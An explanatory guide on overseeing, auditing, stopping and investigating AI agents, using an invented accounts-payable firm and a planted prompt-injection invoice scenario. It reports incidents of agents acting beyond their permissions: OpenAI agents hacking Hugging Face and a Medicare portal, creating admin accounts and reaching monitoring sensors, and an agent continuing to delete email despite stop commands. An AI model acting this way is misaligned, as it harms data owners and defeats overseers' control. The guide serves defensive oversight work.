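The sampling arithmetic assumes that reviewers recognise every error, and many organisations depend on them to do so. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

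In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect that passed the automatic checks, and they told participants that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

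At that 39% detection rate, finding no errors in 300 invoices would support an upper bound of about 2.5% on the error rate, not 1%. The bound is roughly 3 / (n × d), where n is the number of invoices checked and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Invoices may be easier to check than code, so the firm has to measure d with its own clerks.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more attentive, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

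Clerks may do better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, in nine studies but not in four others. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. An accounts payable clerk is such an expert, but almost all the invoices a clerk sees are correct.

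Workload probably affects how well people review, but the evidence is mixed. In the code-review study, the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours and the number of comments fell, which is consistent with a growing backlog. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes earlier findings on time pressure as mixed. Some people stop reviewing altogether when they face many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval.

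The wording of an agent's request also affects the reviewer's decision. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about agents' proposed actions. In one scenario, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals, but it copies individual invoice rows into a file and asks to send the file. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so a plain request looks harmless.

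| What reviewers saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Full log in order of time, with the user's restrictions | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The full log helped far more than the reorganisation, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. For the invoice agent, a useful approval request would show the clerk that account 7731 came from today's email, that nobody has confirmed it, and that all later payments to the supplier will go there. At 33 seconds each, approving all 2,000 daily invoices this way would take more than 18 hours, so the firm should reserve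 such requests for the few risky invoices.

A clearer display can also mislead reviewers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the agent's answer may work better. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on a system's advice when they had to answer first. For example, a clerk reviewing a sampled invoice could enter the correct amount and account from the firm's own records before seeing what the agent had paid.

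*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting wrong proposals among the real ones and using software to block the planted ones before they take effect. It also recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers change or reject a proposal. A clerk who approves 200 payments in ten minutes has not checked them. The firm can calculate its value of d from the planted cases, and showing clerks which ones they missed may help too. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants caught 28% of hidden defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51% in the second, though practice could explain part of the gain.

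### Continuous auditing when the worker is an agent

A traditional audit examines a sample of last year's transactions. Continuous auditing runs tests automatically as the work happens, on every transaction where possible. The invented firm could reconcile all 2,000 payments automatically every night, leaving the clerks free for questions that need judgement.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) names two benefits of continuous testing that also apply to other businesses. Companies find problems sooner, and staff spend less time answering auditors' requests for records. However, the organisation has to build and maintain the software, and internal audit teams often lack the necessary skills. The paper favours continuous tests for controls that can stop working quickly, combined with annual reviews of the wider structure. The firm still needs an independent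 auditor to test the checks themselves.

Continuous tests are more valuable when agents do the work because an agent can repeat the same mistake in every similar case. If the invoice agent's instructions contain an outdated approval threshold, the agent may apply it to every invoice in that range from the first day, whereas a clerk who misremembers the threshold affects only the invoices they handle, and a colleague may notice. One error in a sample should therefore prompt a search for all cases with the same features, as well as a correction.

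Past results also go out of date faster, because a new model version is in effect a new agent. 3,000 clean reviews of the old version do not establish that the new one is equally reliable. Each sampled case needs to be recorded with its model version number, and the count of clean reviews has to restart after a version change. Clerks can begin the new count before the switch by reviewing 300 of the invoices from the test run.

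If the clerks find a wrong decision, the firm can run the same invoice through the same version of the agent 20 times in the test system, without telling the agent that anything was wrong. This test would be impractical with a person. An error in all 20 runs suggests a fault in the instructions or the records, which the firm can correct. An error in only three means the agent decides such cases partly by chance, so a fixed rule or a clerk should decide them instead.

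## Responding to an alert and reconstructing what happened

When a clerk, a rule or a monitor detects a harmful action, the invented firm has to decide what probably caused it, contain the harm, preserve the evidence, find the other affected cases, reverse what it can, notify the people concerned and return the agent to service. Some of these steps overlap. For example, the firm can't wait for an analyst to copy the logs before it calls the bank, because a thief may withdraw the money within minutes.

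### How long real incidents lasted

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague asked an AI agent to analyse it. According to The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026), the agent posted its advice without permission and the first engineer followed it. Engineers without authorisation could then see company and user data until Meta corrected the access about two hours later. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* adds that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but denied that anyone had mishandled user data. The two hours include both detection and repair, and neither account explains how Meta noticed the problem. Because a person had changed the settings, switching off the agent would not have ended the exposure.

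Two longer incidents involved a developer's own agents rather than a customer's. In the first, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits detection to software that uses a language model to triage security records. Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

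OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier chances to notice the problem. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity, which staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity test. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They took the service offline, and testing resumed two days later.

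The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and again concerned OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the attack. That match led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents, nine days after the attack began and 23 days after the June alert.

Harm can also continue after an alert. More than two and a half hours after the 19 July alert, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these secrets gave access to the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

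OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It commissioned an outside review from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review therefore excludes both the decision of 27 June and the response after 19 July.

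The second incident took even longer to come to light. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the first access, which is the delay given in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

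The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, after confirming the flaw and discussing what the closure would disrupt. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the inquiry would also examine why the government's systems had not detected the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

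A faster response is possible. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which monitoring picked up unusual data leaving the system, and the team contained the incident within an hour. These cases are too few to give an average, and a customer's agent in accounts payable leaves different evidence, but they are a reason to plan for delays of days or weeks as well as minutes.

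### Deciding on a probable cause

The analyst's first judgement only needs to be good enough to decide what to stop. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security supplier AttackIQ warns that an attacker using an agent may look much like a company's own agent pushing against its limits. He suggests asking whether the action makes sense for the agent's role and looking at what happened before and after it.

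| Probable cause | Evidence in the invoice case | What to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| An outside attacker | An email contains instructions to the agent, which then changes the accounts of unrelated suppliers | Payments to the changed accounts |
| A user inside the firm | A clerk without the right to edit supplier records asked for the change | The clerk's access to the agent |
| An error | The account number in the record differs from the one the agent read | Payments to that supplier, or the whole task if the error repeats |
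| The agent's own choice | Nobody asked for the change, and the agent took the number from old correspondence | The tool for changing bank details |
| Someone using the agent's credentials | The accounting log contains a change with no matching tool call in the traces | The credentials |

An analyst who can't quickly tell whether an alert is false should assume an attack. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after the Hugging Face incident. It expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show, within 30 minutes of an urgent alert, that the alert is false. In the invented firm's worst scenario, a thief takes €80,000 an hour, so waiting 30 minutes would cost the firm €40,000, and a ten-minute limit would suit it better.

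### Choosing what to stop

The firm can stop as little as one kind of action or as much as every agent built from the same template.

| Choice | What can continue | Cost to the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action, such as paying newly changed accounts | Everything else the agent does | About five suppliers a day wait for a clerk to release €20,000 in payments |
| End the session | New sessions, including one for the next email | One invoice to process again |
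| Revoke the agent's access | Payments already in the queue, and actions through any other account | Clerks have to handle 2,000 more invoices a day |
| Stop all copies | Other software, and changes the agents have already made | Clerks also take over the work of every other agent built from the template |

Ending a session makes sense for an agent that works for hours. The invoice agent finishes a case in seconds, so its session would normally be over before anyone read the alert.

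Whichever option the firm chooses, it has to stop the agent from outside, because a command typed into a chat is more text for the model to interpret, and the model may not follow it. The Tech Portal describes an incident in February 2026 in which Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, the agent in the gym case, to her email. The agent began deleting messages in bulk and kept deleting them despite her commands to stop, until she ended its processes on her computer.

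Revoking an agent's access may not take effect immediately, because a token it obtained earlier may keep working until it expires. The accounting system should therefore also refuse the agent's requests. Goli recommends a tested procedure that halts the agent, revokes its credentials and cancels queued actions. The firm also has to look for accounts the agent created. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had made.

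Stopping every copy depends on a complete inventory. OpenAI first stopped the cybersecurity test, and by 23 July it had reported that all work with the responsible model's family was shut down. Six days later, it found and shut down another version from the same family.

Such a broad stop can be very disruptive. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security compares it to closing an assembly plant because one machine has a problem. He says that most misbehaving agents are just stuck in a loop. Phipps has a commercial interest, since his company sells software that isolates single agents, but that approach is sensible when the fault affects only one agent. If the fault is in a shared template, other agents built from it may repeat the fault.

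### Who does the work while the agent is off

The head of accounts payable, who owns the process, runs it while the agent is off. According to the inventory entry, clerks take over the queue, but 2,000 invoices at five minutes each take 167 hours, which would require about 21 clerks each working an eight-hour shift.

If the firm can spare four clerks, they can process 384 invoices a day. They should start with payments due in the next two days and with suppliers that would stop deliveries if paid late. The backlog would grow by about 1,600 invoices a day, which the firm could probably manage for several days if most suppliers allow 30 days for payment. Clerks who never process invoices by hand may take longer than five minutes on each one, so it helps to give them a few to do by hand every week.

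Stopping the agent halfway through a case can also leave the records incomplete. For example, if it has approved a payment but hasn't yet marked the invoice as paid, a clerk may pay the invoice again. Before clerks take over the unfinished cases, someone should compare them with the payment system and the bank's records.

The firm should decide in advance who may order each kind of stop. OpenAI is now defining who can pause activity, isolate systems, notify others and approve a restart. At the invented firm, the analyst on duty could hold payments to changed accounts without asking anyone. The head of accounts payable or a deputy would decide whether to disable the agent, but the analyst could disable it if neither answered within ten minutes.

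### Preserving evidence and repairing the damage

Before anyone changes or resets the agent, an engineer should save its traces, memory, instructions and settings, along with the model version, the list of tools and the permissions in force at the time. Someone trying to help may overwrite the old instructions while correcting them, and software that resets an agent could destroy some of this evidence. Taking a system out of use need not erase its records. OpenAI, for example, preserved the storage of the service it took offline on 5 July.

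The search for affected cases starts with the alert and works outwards. At the invented firm, an analyst would search every supplier record for the thief's account number, the mailbox for similar emails, and the traces for other runs that read those emails. If the cause was a faulty instruction, the search should cover every case since the firm introduced it. The search should also include the cash-forecasting agent, which may have used false approvals. IT Brew cites a survey by the monitoring supplier WanAware in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the impact within minutes.

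Language models can speed up this work. Hugging Face used them to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and says this took hours instead of days. Commercial models refused the task because the records contained real attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own machines. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

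Repairs should be specific to each case. Restoring last night's copy of the supplier database would remove the false accounts, but also any legitimate changes made since then, so a clerk should confirm each account with the supplier before restoring it. A bank can ask the receiving bank to return a payment, though the thief may already have moved the money. Confidential information that has left the firm can't be recalled.

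The Medicare case is a warning against relying on a general inbox to notify people, since an email there may go unread for days. The firm needs direct contacts at its bank, its main suppliers and the companies that provide its model and accounting software. Before an incident occurs, it should also look up any legal or contractual deadlines for reporting one.

The firm should find and fix the cause before it restarts the agent. OpenAI blocked the known weaknesses before it resumed testing on 7 July. But the leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand that its agents had been communicating with one another, even though staff had noticed this in June. At the invented firm, the process owner and the security team should both approve the restart after reading the earlier responders' notes.

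### Reconstructing the run

Giving the agent the same invoice again may not reveal the cause. The model's output is partly random, so the agent may take different steps. The provider may also have withdrawn the old model version, and the supplier's record and the agent's memory may have changed since the original run.

Feeding the recorded tool results back to the agent removes some of these differences. This works until the agent makes a request it didn't make the first time, because the trace contains no reply to it. The replay also has to run in a test system, or it could send a second payment.

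Replaying a run from identical starting conditions can still give a misleading result. If the agent follows a hidden instruction in 10% of runs, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that ten replays will all look normal. Running the invoice 20 times with the suspicious sentence and 20 times without it is more informative. If the agent changes the account in eight runs with the sentence and in none without it, the sentence very probably causes the change. Only the original trace can show whether the agent received the sentence during the incident.

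Replays also can't show whether the agent acted at all, because someone using stolen credentials would appear in the accounting log under the agent's name. To tell the two apart, the investigator has to match records from several systems. In the packaging supplier's case, the trace should show the model's request for the new account at 10:14:10, followed by tool call T-4 and accounting change A-90412. The model provider should also have a record of the model call. A change without these earlier records suggests that someone used the credentials directly.

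The sign-in log records the time and origin of each login. Scalzi notes that every agent under Microsoft's Agent 365 has its own sign-in log. If the invoice agent always connects from one server, a login from elsewhere suggests that someone else used its credentials. This check works only if the agent has its own account. Fast activity is weaker evidence that the agent itself was acting, because a thief can use a script or another agent. An attacker who controls the agent's server could also forge its traces, so records held by the provider and the bank are more valuable.

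Sometimes another organisation holds the decisive evidence. Hugging Face could tell that an automated agent system had attacked it, but not whose. Besides the matching credentials, its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI's agents had used to store files.

A first reconstruction will probably need corrections. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face added a detailed timeline on 27 July, later corrected its account of how long the attack lasted, and on 30 July corrected what it had said about third parties. The invented firm should date each version of its account and separate confirmed facts from assumptions, especially before accusing a clerk.

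### A day of diverted payments

The following invented timeline applies the procedure to the firm's worst scenario. The firm has no payment cap, and payments leave as soon as the agent approves them. A rule flags any account that receives a payment within a day of being changed, but its alerts go to a queue that nobody reads before 09:00.

| Time | What happens | Money missing |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | The agent follows hidden instructions in an invoice, changes six suppliers' accounts and starts paying them; the first alerts enter the queue | €0 |
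| 08:00 | Nobody has read the alerts | €80,000 |
| 09:00 | A clerk opens the queue and phones two of the suppliers on the numbers already on file; neither has changed banks | €160,000 |
| 09:15 | The analyst holds payments to all recently changed accounts; a clerk asks the bank to recall the earlier payments | €180,000 |
| 09:30 | The analyst cannot rule out stolen credentials and disables the agent; four clerks start on the urgent invoices | €180,000 |
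| 10:00 | An engineer copies the traces, memory and settings | €180,000 |
| 11:00 | A search for the thief's account numbers finds a seventh changed supplier, with no payment due until next week | €180,000 |
| 13:00 | The trace leads to the hidden instructions; two similar invoices are waiting in the mailbox | €180,000 |
| 15:00 | Clerks have confirmed and restored all seven accounts and informed the suppliers | €180,000 |
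| 17:00 | The bank has recovered 15 of the 45 diverted payments | €120,000 |
| 09:00 next day | The process owner and the security team restart the agent without permission to change bank details | €120,000 |

The firm still owes the suppliers the full €180,000, because their invoices were genuine. It lost most of the money before anyone opened the queue. If someone had received the first alert and held the payments within 15 minutes, only €20,000 would have gone to the thief. After it was attacked over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its process so that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

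### When software should stop an agent by itself

Software can react before a person has read the alert, but it will also stop legitimate work. For the invoice agent, an automatic hold on payments to unconfirmed accounts is easy to justify. It would have prevented the whole loss in the timeline, while briefly delaying payments to about five suppliers a day.

Automatically disabling the agent is harder to justify. The detector described earlier, which wrongly flags 1% of harmless invoices, raises about 20 false alerts a day. If each one stopped the agent for 30 minutes, the agent would be off for ten hours a day. Each stop would leave clerks with about 42 invoices to process, which would take three and a half hours and cost €140 at an assumed €40 an hour.

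Suppose an automatic stop ends a diversion two hours sooner, saving €160,000. About 0.9% of this detector's alerts are real. If all the real alerts were diversions, each automatic stop would save €1,440 on average, ten times the cost of a false stop. But most real alerts may concern a single wrong payment, where a stop saves little. If fewer than about one in ten real alerts were diversions, the stops would cost more than they saved. An attacker could also send suspicious invoices on purpose to keep the agent out of service.

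A compromise is to hold the doubtful payments immediately, page someone, and disable the agent only if nobody answers within ten minutes. OpenAI is building a similar system that would end a test if the staff it pages don't respond soon.

Before turning on an automatic block, the firm can run the rule in audit mode for a few weeks and count the legitimate invoices it would have stopped. Scalzi recommends setting Microsoft Defender to block suspicious actions by all cloud agents. For agents on staff computers, where the feature is still in beta, he advises testing the settings on a few machines first.

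## Testing the monitoring and auditing it independently

The invented firm now has an inventory, a risk map, traces, detection rules and a plan for stopping the agent. The documents describing these controls don't show whether they work, so an auditor has to test them. Goli points out that a least-privilege policy doesn't prove that an agent had only the permissions it needed at the time of an incident, and a logging standard doesn't prove that anyone recorded the run in question.

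### Who runs the controls and who tests them

Large organisations commonly divide this work among the process owner, a risk function that sets common rules and challenges managers' decisions, and an internal audit department that reports to the board. At the invented firm, the division could look like this:

| Matter | Process owner | Risk function | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Keeps the invoice agent's entry correct | Decides what every entry must contain | Compares entries with traffic and settings |
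| Loss limit | Sets it at €100,000 per incident | Challenges the figure | Checks that monitoring is fast enough to keep to it |
| Payment alerts | Makes sure a clerk answers them | Reviews alerts that clerks dismissed | Plants test cases and follows what happens to them |
| Shutdown | Decides when to stop the agent and runs the manual queue | Requires regular tests | Observes a test or runs its own |

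Several technical teams also run parts of the monitoring. Goli suggests that the identity team could be responsible for agents' identities, a risk owner for what agents may do, the platform team for enforcing those limits, and security operations for the traces. Each team might pass a review of its own part while an alert gets lost between two of them, so internal audit should test the monitoring from end to end.

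Auditors can't give an independent opinion if they wrote the detection rule they are testing or if the security team picked their sample. A firm too small for an audit department could hire an outside accountant or ask a manager from another part of the business to do the audit.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart is not an oversight control. It lists better evidence: a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

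### Reconstructing a finished case

The auditor picks a completed payment at random from the bank statement and asks someone who did not build the agent to reconstruct it from the records, perhaps within an hour. Picking from the stored traces instead would miss any payment that left no trace.

Suppose the auditor happens to pick the €4,000 payment to the packaging supplier. The bank statement leads to payment P-77108, and the trace leads from there to accounting change A-90412. The start of the trace identifies the email with the new account number. The auditor should also be able to tell which model version was running and whether anyone approved the change.

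It is often hardest to establish why the system allowed an action. Goli recommends that a separate policy layer decide whether to allow it and record that decision with the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval. In this case, the record would show that the accounting system accepted the change because the agent could edit every supplier's details, and that nobody had confirmed the account. The control over bank details would therefore fail the audit, even though the records would pass.

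If the firm overwrites old settings without keeping a history, nobody can tell which permissions the agent had on the day of the payment. The auditor should also choose a refused invoice, which never appears on a bank statement, and a case whose records are almost due for deletion.

In this exercise, the auditor checks whether the firm can explain a payment, even a correct one, rather than sampling finished cases for errors. If investigators fully reconstruct all 20 cases in a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of all cases they could not reconstruct is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. Software can check all 2,000 daily invoices for missing traces, which leaves the auditor more time to examine what the traces contain.

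### Comparing the inventory with observed activity

In the earlier example, network inspection found 12 agents missing from the register. An auditor should repeat the comparison using a fresh export of the network records, because the team that maintains the register may have removed awkward entries from its own list. For each missing agent, the auditor needs to know how long it has been running and why nobody registered it. The auditor could also start a harmless unregistered agent, such as a script that has a model summarise a public web page every hour, and count the days until someone asks about it.

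The same comparison works for single actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that an agent provider's basic compliance task is to exhaustively list the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. Such a list can also help a firm that only uses the agent. The invoice agent's entry names five tools, so a month of its traces should contain calls to those five and no others. A sixth tool would mean that someone changed the agent without updating the entry.

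### Planting harmless cases

The auditor can test whether the monitoring would catch a real problem by creating a harmless one. At the invented firm, the auditor sets up a fictitious supplier with orders, delivery notes and a few months of ordinary history. The firm owns all of the supplier's bank accounts, so the money stays with the firm even if every control fails. The auditor then sends invoices to the normal mailbox. One might contain hidden instructions to change the supplier's bank account to another account the firm owns.

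The finance director and the bank should know about the test, but the clerks and analysts should not. The auditor also needs a sealed list of the planted cases, made in advance. The accountants will use it to remove the false entries, and it prevents a dishonest employee from later passing off a real fraud as part of the test.

A case counts as caught only if someone held the payment within the time limit in the risk map, which was 75 minutes for redirected payments. If there was an alert but nobody read it in time, the case counts as missed.

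Suppose the firm catches 17 of 20 planted cases, a detection rate of 85%. The familiar formula for a 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), gives 69% to 101%, which can't be right. The Wilson interval works better for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n the number of planted cases and z = 1.96. The result is an interval of roughly 64% to 95%. The firm might be missing one such case in 20 or more than one in three. Planting more cases narrows the range slowly:

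| Caught | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 85 of 100 | 85% | 77% to 91% |
| 340 of 400 | 85% | 81% to 88% |

Even a perfect score of 20 out of 20 gives an interval of 84% to 100%.

The interval accounts only for chance, and the single rate can hide a weakness. Suppose the 20 cases included five of each of these kinds:

| Planted case | Caught | 95% interval |
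|---|---|---|
| Changed bank account | 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |
| Payment above the purchase order | 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |
| Second invoice for the same delivery | 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |
| Short delivery with a false excuse | 2 of 5 | 12% to 77% |

The 85% depends on the auditor having planted equal numbers. If false excuses made up 80% of the real problems, and the observed rates were exactly right, the firm would catch only 52% of all real problems (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 100%).

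The test also doesn't measure detection of kinds of harm that nobody planted. Even for the same kind of fault, planted examples may be easier to catch than real ones, as they were at Mohammadi's refund desk. Auditors can reduce this problem by basing some cases on the firm's own past errors and on incidents elsewhere. They can also write new cases for each test, because clerks may catch reused ones only by remembering them.

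As in the tests of the language-model monitor, the auditor needs to pair each planted case with a legitimate one, such as a real change of bank, to count how many legitimate cases the clerks also hold.

### Following alerts and testing the shutdown

The firm can't tell from the detection rate why it missed three of the short deliveries. The software might have raised no alert for the first and sent the alert for the second to the mailbox of a clerk who had left. For the third, a clerk might have opened the alert, believed the supplier's excuse and closed it. Buying better detection software would fix only the first problem. To fix all three, the firm would need to improve the language-model monitor's questions, correct the address and train the clerk.

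The auditor should follow a sample of real alerts in the same way, from when the software raised each one to how staff responded. The sample should include alerts from nights and weekends, and alerts that staff dismissed. OpenAI's staff looked into the alert of 27 June about unusual network activity and decided that the test could continue. An auditor who checked only whether someone opened the alert on time would miss a bad decision of this kind.

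A shutdown test needs a stopwatch and access to the business systems. The auditor puts payments to the fictitious supplier in the queue, asks the analyst on duty to stop the agent, and watches what the accounting and payment systems still accept. An invented test might go like this:

| Minutes after the order | What the auditor observes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The agent's status page changes to "stopped", and no new session starts | Pass |
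| 5 | The accounting system accepts a request made with a token issued before the stop | Fail |
| 20 | The payment system sends 14 queued payments, worth €56,000, to the bank | Fail |
| 30 | Clerks have opened the manual queue and started on the urgent invoices | Pass |

Someone who watched only the status page would report a successful test. At the invented firm, stopping the live agent for 30 minutes delays about 42 invoices, but finding these two faults is worth that small disruption. The first tests can run on a copy of the system.

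The Australian Government's standard for agents also recommends mechanisms for returning a system to its last known safe state. To test this at the firm, the auditor can corrupt the fictitious supplier's record, then check whether staff can restore it without undoing legitimate changes to other suppliers' records.

### Measures that mislead

Managers like to track monitoring with a few figures each month. Some of the easiest figures to collect are poor evidence that it works.

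| Measure | How it misleads | What to measure instead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | It falls when problems become rarer, but also when a renamed field breaks a rule | Share of planted cases caught, by kind |
| Number of policies written | A policy can exist while the agent's settings contradict it | Share of agents whose permissions match their entries |
| Share of registered agents with an owner | It leaves out unregistered agents and owners who don't know their agents | Agents found in traffic without an entry; owners who can describe their agent |
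| Volume of logs | Repeated instructions add volume without adding evidence | Share of random cases that someone can reconstruct |
| Median response time | It hides the few alerts that nobody answered | Share answered within the limit, and the longest delay |

The median response time can be very misleading. If clerks answer 99 alerts in five minutes each and one after ten days, the median is still five minutes.

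Targets also change how people behave. If a manager rewards analysts for closing alerts quickly, the analysts will probably dismiss more of them, so the auditor should reopen some of the dismissed alerts.

### Binding duties under the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, and the Act classifies a system largely by its intended purpose. One high-risk group covers products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The other covers the uses listed in Annex III, which, according to the National Law Review, include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Paying suppliers is not on that list, so the invoice agent is probably not high-risk. An agent that screens the firm's job applicants probably would be, because employment is on the list.

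Duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for the product group to 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons are delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. It did not change the articles on logs, human oversight or deployers' duties.

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically, and Article 14 requires that they be designed so people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also keep the logs that are under their control, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of part of the Act.

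Most firms that buy an agent will be deployers. The European Commission's online edition of *Article 26* lists their main duties. The table pairs some of these duties with evidence an auditor could ask for.

| Deployer's duty | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it | One of them stops the agent in a test without asking for permission |
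| Monitor the system according to its instructions for use | Real alerts, followed through to a decision |
| Suspend use if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and inform the provider or distributor and the authority | A tested shutdown and contact details that someone has tried |
| Report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities | A practice report, with the times |
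| Keep automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months | A log from five months ago, retrieved while the auditor waits |
| Inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work | Dated notices |

Six months is a minimum. The period has to suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially data protection laws, can change it. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. The IAPP says most mid-sized companies have a retention policy but often cannot prove that it covers the AI system or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

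Firms can take on heavier duties without meaning to. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn that a deployer may become subject to a provider's obligations if it repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. This could happen if the personnel department starts using a general office agent to rank job applicants. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then help by supplying documents, disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

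According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if their coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose, so splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the high-risk classification. The guidelines won't be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Systems already in use before the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A firm may not be able to rely on this exemption for long, because agents change often and a new model or tool might count as a significant change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

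### Supervisory guidance and standards

The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, includes a section on AI agents. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access and data handling, where to require human oversight, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict its behaviour. For generative AI in general, the report mentions storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version the firm used and when.

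These are suggestions, and FINRA describes the report as a resource for firms, but its existing rules are binding and apply to any technology. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. A broker that lets an agent act for customers without tracking it could break this rule, even though no rule mentions agents. FINRA says that a firm using generative AI for supervision may consider the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy in its procedures. Planted cases would provide some evidence of these qualities in a language-model monitor.

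The Australian standard is for government agencies and extends an existing technical standard for AI. Under criterion AGT.8.1, agencies "must" continuously monitor individual agents, how they interact with their environment, and the whole system. According to the standard, this may include monitoring for drift from set goals, actions outside an agent's permitted scope, the order of actions, messages between agents, corrupted memory and changes in authorisations. Under criterion AGT.8.2, agencies "should" set up a control tower, a central place to see which agents are running, their risks and their costs.

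The word "must" makes AGT.8.1 firmer than AGT.8.2, but the government presents the whole standard as best-practice guidance, which places no duty on a private company. The invented firm could still use the list under AGT.8.1 as a free checklist.

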